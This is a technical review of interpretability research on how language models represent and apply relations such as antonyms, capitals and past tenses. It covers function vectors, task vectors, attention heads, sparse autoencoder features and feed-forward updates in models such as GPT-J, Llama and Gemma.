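The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits", but adding the vector at layer 9 changed the continuation to "finite". Across many words, the vector raised the rate at which the correct opposite appeared in the next five tokens from 1.5% to 55.2%. On four other sentence templates, the rate rose from below 3% to between 46% and 68%. One of these templates calls for a synonym, but the vector overrode that relation. After "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for", the model wrote "correct". Accepting the opposite anywhere in five tokens was lenient, and the researchers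 added the vector again at every new token. Lenient scoring can't explain the difference, though, because the model almost never produced an opposite without the vector. The result suggests that later layers respond to the vector in much the same way outside lists of examples, although a change of prompt format can weaken the effect.

### Why the vector has to arrive early

Function vectors work best when inserted in the early and middle layers, and their effect falls to nearly zero about two thirds of the way through the model. The sharp drop comes after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B.

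If the vector simply shifted the output towards the right word, the layer would hardly matter, because the residual stream carries any addition forward to the end. In the last layer the arithmetic is particularly simple. Apart from normalization, adding $v$ to the final state $h$ gives the logits

$$(h + v)\,W_U = h\,W_U + v\,W_U$$

The second term raises the same tokens by the same amounts for every operand, so it can't by itself supply a different opposite for each word. Inserting the antonym vector early does supply different opposites. For "static", it raised the log probabilities of "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" by 3.7 to 4.0, which multiplies their probabilities by about 40 to 55. It barely changed those of "counterpart" and "lesser", although both rank highly when the vector itself is read with the logit lens.

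Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers, which produces the answer. They call the vector a reference to a function rather than the function itself. Cyclic relations also support this inference. Adding the same vector each time, as in word arithmetic, can't lead from "big" to "small" and back again, or through the seven days of the week and back to the start. Yet the function vector for "next item" made GPT-J answer "Monday" after "Sunday" and "January" after "December".

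The collapse also roughly indicates where the model applies the relation. If the vector no longer works at layer 50 of 80, the components that respond to it have mostly acted by then, which would put this step largely in the middle layers. This inference is weaker than the first one, because the vector could fail in later layers for other reasons. The last position may already favour a different answer that an added vector can't cancel, or the vector may be too small compared with the state. The additive feed-forward updates that Merullo and colleagues studied work best late in the model, so they are probably a different mechanism.

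Todd and colleagues also tested GPT-J by adding each head's average output at its own layer, instead of summing the outputs of heads from different layers and inserting the sum at one layer. Peak accuracy was about the same for most tasks, so the summing doesn't create the effect. This version can't show whether the summing causes the collapse, because it has no single insertion layer to vary.

### What the vector contains

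The logit lens decodes the antonym vector in GPT-J to "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy" as its top five tokens. These words suggest reversal in general, and none of them is a likely opposite of "good". Most other vectors decode to possible answers. The capitals vector, for example, decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". This difference makes sense because capitals form a category, while opposites don't, since almost any adjective is the opposite of another.

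To test whether a vector could work just by raising the scores of certain words, the researchers constructed artificial vectors that decode to the same words with the same probabilities as the real ones. An artificial antonym vector that matched the top 100 tokens reached 4.8% accuracy, against 48.2% for the real one. Matching all 50,000 or so tokens raised accuracy to 39.6%, but this is weak evidence for the word-score explanation because matching so many scores comes close to specifying the vector itself. The top-100 comparison is more informative, and it shows that the top words leave out most of what makes the vector work.

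Function vectors can be added to one another to some extent. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to give the capital of the first. From these three vectors, Todd and colleagues built a fourth for a task that contributed no examples, the capital of the last item:

$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

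In GPT-J, this sum gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. For the opposite of the last item, the sum was right only 7% of the time, compared with 2% for the direct vector and 25% for the examples. Llama 2 70B did better on opposites, with 47%, 43% and 67% respectively. Even in that model, the sum worked poorly for translation into French (17%, compared with 84% for the examples). Where the sum works, choosing a word from the list and transforming it seem to be partly separate instructions that a model can receive together. For opposites, this applies to Llama 2 70B, the largest model, but hardly at all to GPT-J.

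### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result at about the same time by a shorter route. They used prompts with arrows, such as "happy → sad", and took the whole hidden state at the last arrow as the *task vector*, without looking for particular heads. They wanted to know whether a model's handling of examples splits into two stages:

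$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query. $\mathcal{A}$ turns the examples into a vector without regard to the query, and $f$ applies that vector to the query without looking at the examples again. (This $\mathcal{A}$ is a procedure, unlike the set of heads above.)

In a normal run, the stage that computes the task vector from the examples could also use the query, and the stage that applies the vector to the query could also use the examples. To separate the stages, the researchers extracted the vector with an unrelated dummy word in place of the query. They then ran the model on only the query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's state at one layer with the task vector. On 18 tasks, including antonyms, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt. Without the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.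 The models included GPT-J and LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all of them.

When a prompt contains examples of one task and the vector for another is inserted, the model mostly performs the vector's task. Hendel and colleagues tested this on three pairs of tasks. With examples of the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. On the other two pairs, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers relied mainly on the state at the last token, even though they still had access to the examples. None of the three pairs involved antonyms.

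A task vector replaces the hidden state, while a function vector is added to it. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both kinds on GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B, with antonyms as the baseline task. Task vectors tended to keep working in later layers, where function vectors did not. One explanation they offer is that replacement erases what earlier layers have computed at that position, while addition leaves it in place. A task vector from a late layer may also already contain partial results of later processing. The depth at which an intervention works thus depends partly on the kind of intervention, so the failure of function vectors in later layers doesn't prove that those layers can't use information about the task.

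In the same experiments, both kinds of vector worked about as well for finding the negating word in a sentence as for antonyms. They did much worse at marking which part of the sentence the negation applies to, with accuracies between 0% and 50%, even though the test included only sentences that the models handled correctly when given ten examples.

### Features that detect and execute a task

Neither method explains how the last token gets information about the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. This fits how attention heads work, because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. If the position of "cold" already held information that "cold" is the opposite of "hot", and the position of "slow" held similar information about "slow" and "fast", a head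 could combine both at the last colon.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found such signs in Gemma-1 2B, a model with 18 layers. They first broke task vectors down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Passing a task vector directly through the autoencoder activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, probably because a task vector is an average over many prompts and doesn't resemble any single state the autoencoder was trained on. So they optimized the feature weights to find a small set of features whose weighted sum still made the model perform the task. This removed about 70% of the active features without weakening the effect.

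The features that survived included *task-execution features*. In prompts with arrows, about 90% of their total activation fell on the arrows, where the model has to apply the relation. The antonym feature also activates in ordinary text, for example on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" has appeared. Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples usually improved the model's predictions on one task and left unrelated tasks mostly unchanged.

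A search for the wider circuit found a second group, *task-detection features*, which activate where an example completes the task. About 97% of their activation fell on the example outputs, such as "cold" and "slow", and almost none on the arrows. The attention heads that Todd and colleagues identified also read from the example outputs.

To test whether the execution features depend on the detection features, the researchers removed the detection features while holding every head's attention weights fixed. The matching execution features became much less active. Because the attention weights were fixed, the drop must have come from changes in the information the heads read at each position, together with any processing in the feed-forward layers. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, person to profession and present tense to "-ing" form.

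Detection features steered the model best at layer 11 and execution features at layer 12. Both layers are close to two thirds of the way through the model, considerably later than where function vectors worked well in GPT-J. But the search covered only layers 10 to 17, so it doesn't show that detection starts at layer 11. The name "execution" may also overstate what these features do. A feature that represents the instruction "give an opposite now" would activate on the arrow, and adding it would make the model produce opposites, even if other components determined which opposite to give. Lindsey and colleagues also found antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that names the relation.

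### A second way to choose the heads

Computing the average indirect effect takes many runs and needs shuffled prompts. A newer method does without both. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compare what a head writes during a task with what it would be expected to write at the same kind of token in ordinary text. The expectation is the head's *mean field*. They estimate it from the head's average attention between pairs of token types and the average vectors it reads from each type. For prompts that end in a colon, the head's deviation is

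$$r^{\ell h} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\!\left[z^{\ell h}_{:,X}\right] - \hat{z}^{\ell h}_{:}$$

The deviation vector of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is its average output at the last colon of the task prompts $X$ minus its expected output at a colon. The selected heads are the ten with the longest deviation vectors. Subtracting the baseline matters because some heads write large vectors at every colon, whatever the task. Heads selected without this step had no effect on the capitals task in Gemma-2-2B.

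The two methods also differ in the vectors they add up, which are plain averages for Todd and colleagues and deviations for the new method. Adler and colleagues therefore tried all four combinations. For antonyms in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the share of correct answers without examples was:

| Heads selected by | Location | Sum of average outputs | Sum of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indirect effect | mostly layers 12–15 | 57% | 82% |
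| Mean-field deviation | mostly layers 6–9 | 79% | 76% |

Only two of the ten heads appeared in both selections, so two nearly separate groups of heads at different depths can each produce a working antonym vector. In GPT-J, the two selections shared seven heads for antonyms. All four combinations scored 84–86%, while ten random heads scored at most 1%.

The low figure of 57% depends partly on how the researchers added the vector to the model. When they added each head's vector at its own layer and with a larger scale, the same combination reached 79% and the other three were between 77% and 86%. Neither selection is better in general. When the researchers inserted the sum at a single layer, the heads chosen by indirect effect gave the right capital 91% of the time and the mean-field heads 1%. For French translation, the mean-field heads did better, reaching up to 38% compared with 10%.

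Antonyms are a hard case for the indirect effect because a model can often guess the opposite even from shuffled examples. Gemma-2-2B gave the right antonym an average probability of 0.35 on such prompts, compared with 0.04 for French translations. This higher baseline leaves less room to measure a head's contribution and makes the ranking noisier. But noise alone would not produce a second group of heads that works. The earlier heads may write information that the later ones collect. In a study of the same model, cited by Adler and colleagues, Bakalova and colleagues found that early layers add context to each example and later layers combine the examples into a representation of the task. Nobody has yet shown that the two groups of antonym heads are related in this way. Until someone does, a statement like "Gemma-2-2B represents the antonym task in layers 12 to 15" describes only where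 one selection method finds the heads.

In smaller models, the vector may specify only the kind of answer. Adler and colleagues added a deviation vector for capitals to the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. The model output a capital city in all 120 tests, but it was the correct one only once, by chance.

### What a fixed vector leaves out

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, worked out exactly how examples change the output of a single head. Let $u'$ be the output that the head would have if it could not read the examples. With the examples, its output is

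$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of the head's attention that stays on tokens outside the examples, and $b$ is what the head reads from the examples. If a head at the last colon of "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" puts 80% of its attention on the example pairs, $w$ is 0.2. The examples contribute a vector, but they also shrink the head's response to everything else by a factor of five. Function vectors supply something like the first effect and leave out the second.

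The omission seems to matter. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers averaged $w$ and $b$ over many prompts and applied them at the fixed tokens of the prompt template, such as the labels around the query. On a word task that they class as linguistic, this gave 71.9% accuracy, close to the model's 73.4% with eight examples in the prompt. With only the scaling or only the added vectors, accuracy was zero. Addition alone can still work in some cases, since an ordinary function vector, added in one place, reached 18.0% on the same task and 63.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The version with only $b$ adds vectors at every layer, which may disturb the model in ways that a single addition does not.

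Including the query and output tokens did not improve the result on that task (71.1%), which fits the idea that the model gathers a simple relation at a few fixed positions near the end of the prompt. On sequence reversal, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B got 48.4% right with examples but only 6.3% with either a function vector or a task vector. Applying the scaling and the added vectors at all positions raised this to 51.6%. One vector at the last token isn't enough when the answer depends on the order and content of a whole input, and for Qwen3-4B much of the missing information was at the input's own positions.

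## Whether the same relation vector serves different prompts

The antonym vector that Todd and colleagues took from lists of word pairs also makes GPT-J produce opposites in ordinary sentences. This suggests that the vector represents the relation abstractly, which could mean either that adding it makes the model give opposites in many kinds of prompt (causal abstraction) or that the model forms the same vector whichever kind of prompt it reads (invariance). Neither implies the other, because two very different vectors could both lead to opposites, and a vector that is the same in every format could have no effect on the output.

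### Whether the model needs function-vector heads

The standard way of choosing the heads shows only that their outputs can restore the right answer. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tested whether models depend on these heads, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated up to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They did the same with induction heads for comparison.

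In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both mechanisms, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated each ablation while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, the 6-layer Pythia-70M.

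Earlier studies favoured induction heads partly because they used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads on that measure. The two mechanisms also seem to be linked in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and the reverse never happened.

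Models therefore rely on function-vector heads, but some heads that respond to the examples push the output away from the right answer. Wang calls these "cancellers" and the heads that support the answer "writers". Wang tested only small models (Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with 24 layers each, and Pythia-1B, with 16) on synthetic tasks. Each prompt had four examples like "3,5,A", in which a hidden rule assigned A or B to a pair of digits, such as A if they add up to more than 7. One family of rules used mostly comparisons like this, and the other used divisibility. Wang changed the rule behind the examples, kept the query the same, and measured how much of the resulting change in the answer each head's direct contribution could reproduce. A head counted as a writer if it moved the answer at least 5% of the way in the right direction, and as a canceller if it moved it at least 5% the other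 way.

On new prompts, setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. The near-perfect cancellation in Pythia-410M, where removing both groups hardly changed the model's preference for the right answer, was unusual. In Pythia-1B with divisibility rules, removing the writers lowered the gap in log probability between the right and wrong answers by 0.99, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.21, and removing both lowered it by 0.78. Even in Pythia-410M, the balance depended on the method, since replacing both groups' outputs with averages instead of zeros lowered the gap by 0.17.

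The models were also bad at these tasks, getting 55–61% right where guessing gives 50%. Replacing both groups with their averages raised accuracy in all six cases. So "writer" describes a head's effect on the average gap between two scores, which doesn't always lead to more correct answers.

On antonyms, the writer heads kept their role but the canceller heads did not. In Pythia-410M, removing the writers for either family of rules lowered the logit of the correct opposite. Removing the cancellers for the comparison rules also lowered it, by 1.56, so these heads helped the model give the correct opposite. Removing the cancellers for the divisibility rules had almost no effect. Wang chose the candidate heads by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples. A standard function vector uses heads chosen by their average indirect effect instead, so it may contain few cancellers.

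### Ranking heads by effect and by similarity

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tests for invariance by comparing the vectors that a model forms for the same relation in different prompt formats. It covers seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, each in three formats: English word pairs, French word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and 70B (80 layers), and Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) and 72B (80 layers).

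They ranked every attention head twice. The first ranking used the average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged it over all three formats. The second used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they took its output at the last token of every prompt and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs. They then checked whether prompts with the same relation had more similar outputs, regardless of format:

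$$\mathrm{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(\mathrm{RSM}_{\ell j},\, \mathrm{DM}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{RSM}_{\ell j}$ is the table of similarities for head $j$ in layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{DM}$ is a table with 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for all others, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. With four prompts and invented similarities, two heads might compare like this:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
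|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym word pairs, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plural word pairs, plural multiple choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Antonym word pairs, plural word pairs | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonym word pairs, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural word pairs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

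Head A scores 0.83, the highest possible value with so few pairs. Head B scores −0.21 because its output depends mainly on the format.

In all four models, none of the top five heads by causal effect was among the top five by similarity, and the two top tens shared at most one head. The rankings overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top 100s share 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance. Both kinds of head lie at similar depths, so they are not split between middle and late layers.

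Opiełka and colleagues call the summed outputs of the heads with the highest similarity scores a *concept vector*. In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors grouped mostly by relation, while function vectors grouped by format. For the same relation, function vectors from word pairs and from multiple-choice questions had a cosine similarity close to zero. Concept vectors still contained some information about the format.

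Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice questions called for the word itself, so the grouping does not arise only because the model outputs a letter in one format and a word in the other. Another possible explanation is that the function vector mixes heads for the relation with heads for multiple choice. To test this, the researchers separately examined the three heads that ranked in the causal top ten for every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation, but between formats, their outputs for the same relation were again nearly orthogonal. The same heads thus carry "opposite" as different vectors in the two formats.

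Despite this, the function-vector heads partly pass the causal test. The researchers took average head outputs from multiple-choice prompts and inserted them into English word-pair prompts whose examples no longer illustrated the relation. The strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. The increase was 0.41 from French to English word pairs, but at most 0.02 from either language to multiple choice. None of the top five concept-vector heads ranked among the five most effective heads in any of the six combinations of formats.

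### Steering with both kinds of vector

The concept vectors might still be useful to the model in another setting. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation, two examples of English-to-French translation, and a query. The models usually continued with a translation. The researchers then added a vector for the first relation to the residual stream at the last token.

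For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally gives a probability of 49% to the start of a French word and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most from each antonym vector, in percentage points:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
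| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French opposites of "salty". Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with the bracket. The function vector thus reflects the language or layout of its source. Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the source.

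In a second version of the test, the examples were Spanish opposites and Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to produce the Spanish opposite, such as "muerto" for "vivo". These vectors seem to represent the relation independently of language, like the antonym features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Concept vectors had hardly any effect on prompts without examples. They can strengthen a relation that competes with another in the prompt, but they can't introduce one that the prompt lacks. The researchers also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, choosing the strength that worked best on antonyms. The results therefore show that later layers can respond to concept vectors, but they are weaker evidence that those layers do so in a normal run. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect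 the relation that function-vector heads then apply, or may form a separate backup circuit, but they tested neither idea.

Invariance may also be limited to some relations. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same researchers, found invariant vectors for antonyms but not for "previous" and "next". Because they looked for heads that separate all the relations at once, they could have missed a head that specializes in antonyms.

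### Other wordings and other languages

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to what a vector does, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence that two vectors have different functions. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted vectors for 12 tasks, using eight wordings of each task, and tested every vector on the other seven wordings. The vectors were differences between average hidden states with and without examples, not sums of head outputs. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors reached 73.8% accuracy on the wording they came from and 74.4% on other wordings. Across six models, the task explained 40–58% of the variation in how well vectors transferred, and adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more.

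This supports abstraction in the causal sense, though the test was easier than switching to multiple choice. All eight wordings name the relation and call for a direct answer, as in "The opposite of X is" or "antonym(X) =", so the vectors never had to supply the relation on their own. Nadaf also reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, and counts an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the next five tokens.

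Function vectors for translation can work for languages that weren't in the examples they come from. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs in three models with 2–3 billion parameters. Each vector also raised correct translations in other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, in the model's ranking of next tokens. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. The three translation directions shared eight of their top ten attention heads in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and seven in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from the residual stream, translations got worse in several languages, while scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1–2 points.

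A better rank doesn't necessarily mean a correct translation, since a word can rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place and still be very unlikely to be chosen. But the result is consistent with the steering experiments, in which function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did. A function vector may contain something like "answer in another language", and the rest of the prompt may determine which language.

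### Instructions and examples

A user can also ask for an opposite with an instruction instead of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended the function-vector procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, 2025). They had a larger model write instructions for 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best for each task.

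The procedure needs prompts that hide the task. An instruction has no example answers to shuffle, so the researchers replaced the instruction with one of three kinds of text of similar length and probability: tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They averaged each head's effect over all three kinds and kept the top 20 heads.

Instructions also produce vectors with the right causal effect. Adding these vectors about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on prompts with only a query word from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But most of the 20 heads for instructions differed from the 20 for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B and four in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, though this is far more than the overlap expected by chance, which is less than one head.

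Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain comes from adding a larger vector. In the OLMo 2 models, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Example vectors worked even in the base model, before either stage.

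The low overlap is weaker evidence of separate representations than it seems, because the two searches used different uninformative prompts. Using examples alone, Adler and colleagues found two sets of antonym heads in Gemma-2-2B that both worked but shared only two of ten heads.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap by selecting heads based on the content of their outputs. They applied the logit lens to every head's output and looked for words that describe the task. For "The antonym of push is", the outputs of heads in layers 13 and 17 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct decode to words like "opposite" and "reverse", not to "pull". On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these *lexical task heads* were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples.

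Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads do the same job in both cases by inserting the heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only a query word. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so they are only a small part of the mechanism for some relations. These heads show evidence of both kinds of abstraction, because they write similar words in both styles of prompt and their outputs help the model answer.

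The threshold for inclusion was low, since a head needed only one matching word among its top ten tokens in 10% of prompts. The method also misses heads whose outputs don't resemble any word. The heads are not specific to one relation. For example, the layer 13 head that decodes to "opposite" for antonyms decodes to "multiple" for plurals.

These heads may help explain why a prompt's wording affects accuracy so much. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same antonym queries can differ by a factor of four between prompts. Successful prompts activated more lexical task heads and activated them more strongly. When the researchers amplified the heads' outputs in prompts that had failed, some answers became correct, and later heads that retrieve the answer responded more strongly. Many failures may therefore come from a weak signal for the right relation rather than from a different representation of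 it.

### How examples add up to a vector

Some of the variation between function vectors comes from the way a model builds them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this mainly in Gemma-2-2B, with three, five or ten examples per prompt. To isolate the contribution of example $i$, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query. The function-vector heads then produced a smaller vector $v_i$. The researchers tested whether the full vector is a weighted sum of these:

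$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

They fitted one weight for each position in the list and used the same weights for all prompts in a batch. The weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector on every task and explained at least 87.5% of the variance. When added to prompts without examples, it kept most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

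This additive structure could explain why function vectors depend on format. In a list of French opposites, every example contributes its language as well as its relation, and a weighted sum would keep both. The experiments don't test this directly, because they varied how clear the examples were rather than their format.

Clear examples have more influence than ambiguous ones. The pair "run → ran" is clear because it fits only the past tense, while "cut → cut" also fits simple copying. In the intact model, where later examples can attend to earlier ones, prompts with three clear examples out of ten past-tense pairs gave those three 61% of the heads' attention to the examples. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, the clear examples' share fell to 32%, close to the 30% of an equal split.

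Access to earlier examples could improve the vector by changing the heads' attention weights or by changing the content those weights are applied to. The researchers separated these effects by combining the attention weights from one run with the content from another. Changes in attention helped more consistently than changes in content, which sometimes made the vector worse.

They also replaced either the examples or the query word before the last token's attention was computed. With ambiguous prompts, replacing the examples shifted attention away from the unambiguous examples and usually lowered the vector's accuracy. Replacing the query word mainly reduced the total attention to the examples. In the capitalization task, the query word helped identify the relevant examples. In the other ambiguous tasks, the model identified the relation mostly from the examples, with little help from the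 query word.

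## Feed-forward layers that apply a relation

Todd and colleagues inferred that a function vector triggers computation in later layers that produces the answer. Feed-forward layers seem to perform part of that computation. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers turn a country into its capital by adding a vector. The same vector works for many countries, and it also works in a prompt that has nothing to do with capitals.

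### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo and colleagues gave a model a prompt containing a question about the capital of Somalia, the answer, and a question about the capital of Poland. They applied the logit lens at the last token after each of the model's 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. The output was nonsense at layers 0 to 11. The top token was "St" at layer 14, "Poland" at layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end.

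They divide this process into stages. During *argument formation*, the operand, which they call the argument, becomes the top token at the last position, even though the model is about to output a different word. During *function application*, the answer abruptly replaces the operand. During *saturation*, the answer stays on top through the remaining layers. On a plot of the two words' ranks by layer, the lines cross and form an X.

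The X-shaped pattern appeared on average for capital cities, past tenses and capitalizing colour words, in models from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). The researchers estimate that the lines crossed at a similar relative depth in all of them, about two thirds of the way through. In the Poland example, though, layer 19 is the 20th of 24, closer to the end than to the middle.

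Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, also found the first two stages in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, again numbered from 0. The country emerged at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. But they plotted probabilities instead of ranks, and the probabilities of both words fell sharply at the end. A word can stay in first place while its probability drops, so "saturation" of the ranking doesn't mean that the last layers have no effect. When Lv and colleagues counteracted the final layer's tendency to favour common words, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

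### Transplanting the update

The logit lens shows when "Warsaw" takes over but not which component is responsible. Merullo and colleagues looked at the state just before and just after the feed-forward layer at layer 19:

$$\tilde{x}_{19} + o_{19} = x_{19}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{19}$ includes the layer's attention output but still decodes to "Poland", while $x_{19}$ decodes to "Warsaw". The difference between them is $o_{19}$, the output of the feed-forward layer. If $o_{19}$ contains only the fact that Poland's capital is Warsaw, it should be useless for any other country, but if it contains the relation, it should also turn "China" into "Beijing".

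To find out, the researchers built prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally repeat "China" next, and nothing in the text suggests capital cities. They replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland prompt. They did the same for the other two tasks, each time with a vector from a single prompt.

| Task | Target becomes the top token | No real effect |
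|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower case → capitalized | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Verb → past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The top-token rates for capitals and past tenses are low, but the vectors raised the target's rank much more often than they put it first. The right capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average, and the capitals of US states, included as a harder test, from about 17th to 4th. For past tenses, regular verbs rose from about 7th to 3rd and irregular ones from about 6th to 3rd, so the vector doesn't just add "-ed". When the vector for capitals failed, the country usually remained the top token, but sometimes another city ranked first, as when the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

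It may seem odd that one fixed vector can produce different capitals, since adding a vector late in the model changes each word's logit by roughly the same amount for every operand. The operand's own state makes the difference. With invented logits, and leaving out normalization, the sum could look like this:

| Token | "China" state | "Poland" state | Update | "China" + update | "Poland" + update |
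|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 14 | 5 | −4 | 10 | 1 |
| Poland | 5 | 14 | −4 | 1 | 10 |
| Beijing | 9 | 3 | +3 | 12 | 6 |
| Warsaw | 3 | 9 | +3 | 6 | 12 |

The update lowers the scores of all countries and raises those of all capitals. "Beijing" becomes the top prediction in one case and "Warsaw" in the other because the model's state already favoured that capital before the update. This is the word arithmetic of Mikolov and colleagues, carried out inside a transformer. This account would also explain the error with Armenia if the model's state for "Armenia" didn't favour Yerevan enough.

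Lv and colleagues found a fixed component of this kind without a transplant. They approximated each feed-forward output in GPT-2 Small as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\ell} \approx b_{\ell} + \sum_j w_{\ell j}\, a_{\ell j} + w_{\ell}\, h_{\ell-1}$$

The vector $b_{\ell}$ is the same for every country. At layer 10, where the capital overtakes the country, they projected it onto the plane that contains the output vectors of the two words. Its cosine similarity with the direction from country to capital was 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the layer's whole output. A random direction in the plane would score at least 0.946 about one time in ten for any given country, but they got a similar value (0.821) at layer 27 of GPT-2 Large, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

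### Limits of the transplant

The transplant works well only when it replaces several layers. With the vector in just one layer, the target rose in the ranking but didn't reach the top, and the gain was about the same for any single layer from 18 onwards. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model normally makes several similar updates in a row. If so, layer 19 is where a gradual change happens to move the target into first place, and the function is applied less abruptly than the decoded tokens suggest.

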